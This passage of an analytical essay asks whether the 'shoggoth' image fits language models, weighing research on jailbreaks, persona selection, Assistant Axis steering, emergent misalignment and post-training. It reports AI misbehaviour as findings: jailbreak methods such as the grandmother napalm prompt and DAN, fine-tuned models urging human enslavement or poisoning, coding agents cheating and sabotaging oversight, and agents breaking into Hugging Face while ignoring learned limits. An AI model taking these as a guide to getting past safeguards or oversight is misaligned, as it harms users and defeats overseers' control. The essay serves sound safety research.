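But imitation describes what a model does, and two good mimics can work very differently. *Against LLM Reductionism* warns against assuming too quickly that something must, or cannot, happen inside a system because it was trained to predict text. It also describes what happens inside as "more alien, more eldritch" than human thought, while admitting to a rudimentary understanding of it. The warning is sound, and it applies equally to the assumption that a model's inner workings are eldritch.

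The choice of monster also raises a moral objection. Farrell points out that shoggoths are slaves who revolt, and that racist fears of immigrants helped inspire Lovecraft's mythology. There is something dehumanising about using such a creature to represent the collected writing of millions of people, as though their ordinary speech were a horror that needed a polite mask. This objection counts against the drawing as rhetoric, but it can't show that the drawing is wrong about how a model works. Leahy gave his own advice to "dehumanise" for a different reason, to stop people from seeing a person in a program.

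### What does a jailbreak show?

In TIME, Leahy observed that an unexpected prompt makes the smiley face slip, and drew a conclusion from this about the non-human understanding beneath. At least two other explanations fit the observation, though the explanations differ in what else they predict. Training may be incomplete, since developers can reward good answers to only so many prompts, and an unusual prompt may produce a reply that training never made rare. Or the prompt may lead the model to continue the text as a different character.

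| Explanation | What else it predicts |
|---|---|
| Incomplete training | Failures cluster around unusual prompts, have little in common, and become rarer when developers train on them |
| Change of character | The new behaviour suits the role in the prompt, lasts for several turns, and differs from one role to the next |
| Hidden mind with its own aims | The same aims appear under many different roles, including the polite one |

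Sydney's behavior looks most like a change of character. Shanahan and colleagues note that the rejected lover and the AI that attacks humans to protect itself are both stock figures in fiction, so a model has many examples to draw on once a conversation heads that way. DAN fits this explanation even better, since the prompt named the character and described how it should behave. They write that a jailbreak does show that the base model can support unpleasant characters, but that it is a mistake to see "an entity with its own agenda".

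A commenter on *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* discussed two messier cases. In the first, a jailbreak asks the model to play a grandmother whose bedtime stories contain a recipe for napalm. The model takes on the new role but partly keeps the old one, because post-training has fixed the assistant so firmly. In the second, the user makes the model repeat a word over and over until it starts to produce stray text that no character would say, a little of it memorised from the training data. According to the commenter, the model can no longer identify which character to play and goes back to behaving like a base model, which makes this a case of incomplete training.

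A commenter in the same discussion offered some evidence for the metaphor, having found that ChatGPT and Bing, when put under pressure, kept returning to the same friendly behaviour and the same interest in rights. A hidden mind would lead to some consistency of this kind, but so would similar post-training, which is how another commenter explained it, or training on the same stories about robots that want to be free.

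A jailbreak by itself is little evidence that a chatbot hides a mind with its own aims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance of such a mind and a 99% chance that users will find a jailbreak whether or not it exists. Finding one should leave the estimate at 20%. If ten unrelated jailbreaks all reveal the same aim, and this would happen 80% of the time with a hidden mind and 10% of the time without one, the estimate should rise to 67%. But it should rise only to 29% if shared training data and post-training would produce the same pattern half the time without a hidden mind.

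Jailbreaks are even less useful for testing the narrower claim that the model works in a non-human way but has no aims of its own, because that claim doesn't predict anything in particular about what a jailbroken model will say. The dispute also matters less for safety than it might seem, since a blackmail message reaches its victim even if the chatbot sent it in character. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the line between playing an agent and being one starts to blur when a chatbot can use tools such as email.

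## What has research found beneath the assistant persona?

Jailbreaks are poor evidence about what lies beneath a chatbot's persona, so researchers have also studied the network's internal activity, the effects of further training, and how well the model predicts human behaviour. The word "alien" combines three separate questions about a model: whether its reasoning is unlike human reasoning, whether it has goals of its own behind the persona, and whether people can understand what happens inside it. A model could reason strangely without having goals of its own, or pursue a goal anyone would recognise in ways nobody can trace.

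### What "alien" can mean

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways researchers use the word "alien." They may mean that a system's abilities don't line up with human ones, that its goals differ from ours but could still be described, or that it produces ideas humans were unlikely to reach but can follow once they see them. The paper focuses on a stronger possibility, that a model uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept.

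Part of the case is mathematical. Finite descriptions can be listed, but an idealised internal state has too many possible properties to list, so some properties have no description. This is equally true of the weather, and it doesn't mean that any trained model uses such a property. Pierucci and colleagues call this an empirical question and propose a research programme for finding such concepts, but they do not show that any exist. Their most useful point is that researchers usually start from a human label, such as refusal or deception, and look for it in the network. That method is bound to find the parts of a model that match human ideas.

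In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used "alien" in another way. He meant that machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence and can't be placed on the same scale. He also wrote that AI is "grown more than designed", which is almost what Leahy says. An AI system can be dangerous without matching people at everything if it surpasses them at enough things.

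Pachocki wants AI to act with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity", and thinks training has made some progress toward that. Leahy thought good and evil made no sense as descriptions of an alien. Pachocki did not describe a mask over insanity, and he counts RLHF as progress on alignment, which Leahy refused to do. They are closer on what should happen next, since Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

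### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose a rival to the shoggoth metaphor in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This builds on the older idea of the model as a simulator but is more specific about what training does.

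In the formal statement of *The persona selection model*, each training example counts as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would have given that answer gain weight, and the others lose it. For a character $c$, a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 98% of the weight to a competent assistant and 2% to a malicious one, and training rewards a reply with a hidden security flaw. If the competent assistant would write such a reply 1% of the time and the malicious one 50%, the malicious assistant's weight rises to about 51%. But if the user had asked for flawed code to use in a security class, both might comply 90% of the time, and the weight would stay at 2%. A change of character affects the replies to every prompt, whereas the RLHF formula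 adjusts replies to one prompt at a time.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does. They set out several views of what else might be there, with the shoggoth at one end and the operating system at the other:

| View | What lies behind the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The model itself has goals, perhaps inscrutable ones, and plays the Assistant to serve them |
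| Router | A simple mechanism switches between characters and may in effect pursue a goal, such as keeping users engaged |
| Actor | Another human-like character plays the Assistant, and may distort the part |
| Operating system | Nothing with goals; the model only runs the simulation |

The router is the least familiar of these and possibly the most worrying in practice. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would get a false impression, but checking the characters' honesty wouldn't reveal the problem, because neither has lied.

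Some evidence counts against a shoggoth. A creature with its own agenda might show itself when nobody is talking to the Assistant. But when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips". That is the standard example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training taught the model this goal.

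Other evidence counts against the view that the model is only a neutral simulator. In one test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, a probability problem for heads and a plan to poison a city's water for tails. The message broke off before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal odds across 50 versions of the test. Claude was completing the user's message, so post-training had changed more than how the Assistant talks. Studies comparing base and post-trained models have also found some internal features that exist only after post-training, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

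Marks and colleagues say the coin flip could be explained by a shoggoth that has absorbed the Assistant's preferences, or by the Assistant's traits carrying over into other text. Either way, the preference is the Assistant's, so the test gives no evidence of an alien goal. They are unsure how complete their account is. They also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find mostly human-like features even if a model contained many others.

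### How firmly is the Assistant in place?

If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to locate it among the others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for three models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. They averaged the activations, the numbers a network computes as it produces text, for each role and for the ordinary Assistant. They then subtracted the average across the roles from the Assistant's average. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, which they named the Assistant Axis. It nearly matched the direction along which the roles differed most.

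Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model is writing. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen answered as an economist born in São Paulo or a software developer called Alex Carter. Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, and Llama was split between human and nonhuman ones. When steered further, Llama and Gemma began writing mystical, theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues read this prose as the average of the characters least like the Assistant, which would mean it isn't the voice of something behind the mask.

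The axis also exists before post-training. When the team steered two base models toward the Assistant end, completions of "My job is to" shifted toward therapists and consultants and away from religious callings. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human types already present in the base models.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant character. Jailbreaks that assigned a harmful persona succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same sort of harmful question was asked directly. Even without a jailbreak, models drifted away from the Assistant in simulated conversations when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature, though they stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing. The user's latest message predicted well how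 close a model was to the Assistant, but not how far it had moved since its previous reply. That suggests long conversations like Sydney's go wrong more because of what people have started to say by then than because of their length.

The team then tried to keep the models in the Assistant persona. Whenever the activations fell below a set level along the axis, the team raised them back to that level and changed nothing else. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

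This is good evidence that the friendly manner is easy to displace and that other characters replace it. It is weaker evidence that there is nothing besides characters, because Lu and colleagues built their map only from roles they had asked the models to play. Its main dimensions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. They think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

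### Emergent misalignment

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an accidental finding by Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw that nothing in the data pointed out. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested antifreeze muffins to a user who was tired of her husband.

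It did this 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment. Smaller models showed less of it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four model families and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned:

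| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code caused most of the drop in good behaviour. In Qwen3, though, about a third of the drop also appeared after training on good code, so some of the good behaviour was fragile under any further training.

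One reading is that this behaviour was already present beneath the assistant persona. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta that the work supports a growing suspicion that all alignment methods are "highly superficial". Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the company AE Studio wrote in the Wall Street Journal that they had easily drawn such behaviour out of GPT-4o. Al-Sibai reports in *This Machine Hates* that they used the word "Shoggoths" for it.

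*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared how likely a base model, its assistant version and a copy of the assistant trained on insecure code were to produce one of the murderous replies from Betley's study. The assistant was very unlikely to produce it, but the base model and the insecure-code copy gave it similar, much higher probabilities. Giordani concluded that training on insecure code had eroded the assistant's earlier alignment and let the base model's behaviour return.

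The other reading is that training selected a different character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into millions of simpler features, to find which features in GPT-4o became more active after the bad training. The feature with the most control over the misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature made a normal model malicious, and weakening it stopped a corrupted model from misbehaving. Some reasoning models also wrote about a "bad boy" persona in their working notes.

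Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features in four other models back through a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. The nasty character that appears therefore comes from human writing.

Several results favour a change of character over the removal of a mask. Betley's team found that a model trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions far more often than models trained not to refuse harmful requests, yet it still refused to supply a napalm recipe. If the insecure code had merely removed a mask, the two kinds of model should have been similar. Wang and colleagues got the same broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so there was little of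 that mask to remove. As Giordani himself notes, training on the same insecure code did no such harm when the user asked for it for educational purposes, which is what the persona selection model predicts.

A comparison with base models only partly supports the idea that misaligned models are base models whose mask has slipped. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored pretrained and misaligned models on the same questions. On 1,414 everyday questions, the average correlation was 0.30, so one model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the other's. The average scores usually differed as well. Some of the base model's behavior seems to return, but most of the pattern in the misaligned models' scores has another source.

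Costa and Vicente propose another explanation, that the training damages a model's ability to portray any character. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before training on insecure code and 73% afterwards, though training on secure code raised the figure too, to 48%. This damage could occur alongside a change of character.

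Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment with 200 good examples. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further harmless training hid the problem from general tests and left it intact on prompts resembling the original bad data. The mask metaphor suits this case rather well, because a pleasant manner hid bad behaviour, although researchers had trained both into the model.

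### Which is more human, the model or the mask?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base and post-trained models with human behaviour and found that the base models behaved more like people. Leahy's picture suggests the opposite, with a friendly human surface over something inhuman.

The researchers collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people saw real and made-up compound words, such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and pressed a key to show whether each was real. The researchers gave a model the transcript so far and measured the probability it assigned to the key the person pressed. The score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. A model scores 0.22 if it gave the person's choice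 an 80% chance, and 0.92 if it gave it a 40% chance.

Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. All three are below 0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small effect. But in Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models' predictions kept improving.

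The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases and rules of thumb, and that post-training replaces these with correct answers. On this measure, a chatbot can become less humanlike by making fewer mistakes. Post-training doesn't have to have this effect. After its developers trained it on data from psychology experiments, a model called Centaur predicted people's behavior better, even on new tasks.

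The study is evidence against the idea that only the mask of a language model is human. But it doesn't show whether a base model thinks like a person, and it doesn't measure friendliness or goals.

### Does the mask still look thin?

The meme's tiny smiley suited the small part RLHF played in 2022, but developers have since added far more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues accept that this could weaken their account. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so the method can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account did not become less reliable during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

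Research on whether post-training adds anything new is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to gain a skill at chess puzzles that they had lacked.

Reinforcement learning can change which character appears. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice, giving it only a score for each answer and no bad examples to copy, and it became broadly misaligned. In models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not broad misalignment. This narrower problem looks more like a habit learned from the task than a sign of a monster beneath the persona.

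Pachocki expects the pressure to get worse. He thinks that a model with generally decent thoughts, if trained hard enough on very difficult objectives, can learn to distort those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He also describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits that training had taught them in different settings. Some of the training carried over to the new situation and some did not, so a mask that is either on or off doesn't describe this well.

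The image of a thin layer over an unchanged base model therefore fits systems in 2026 less well than it fit ChatGPT in 2022. Heavy training may change how a model reasons, and developers are finding that reasoning harder to check. OpenAI has relied on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.
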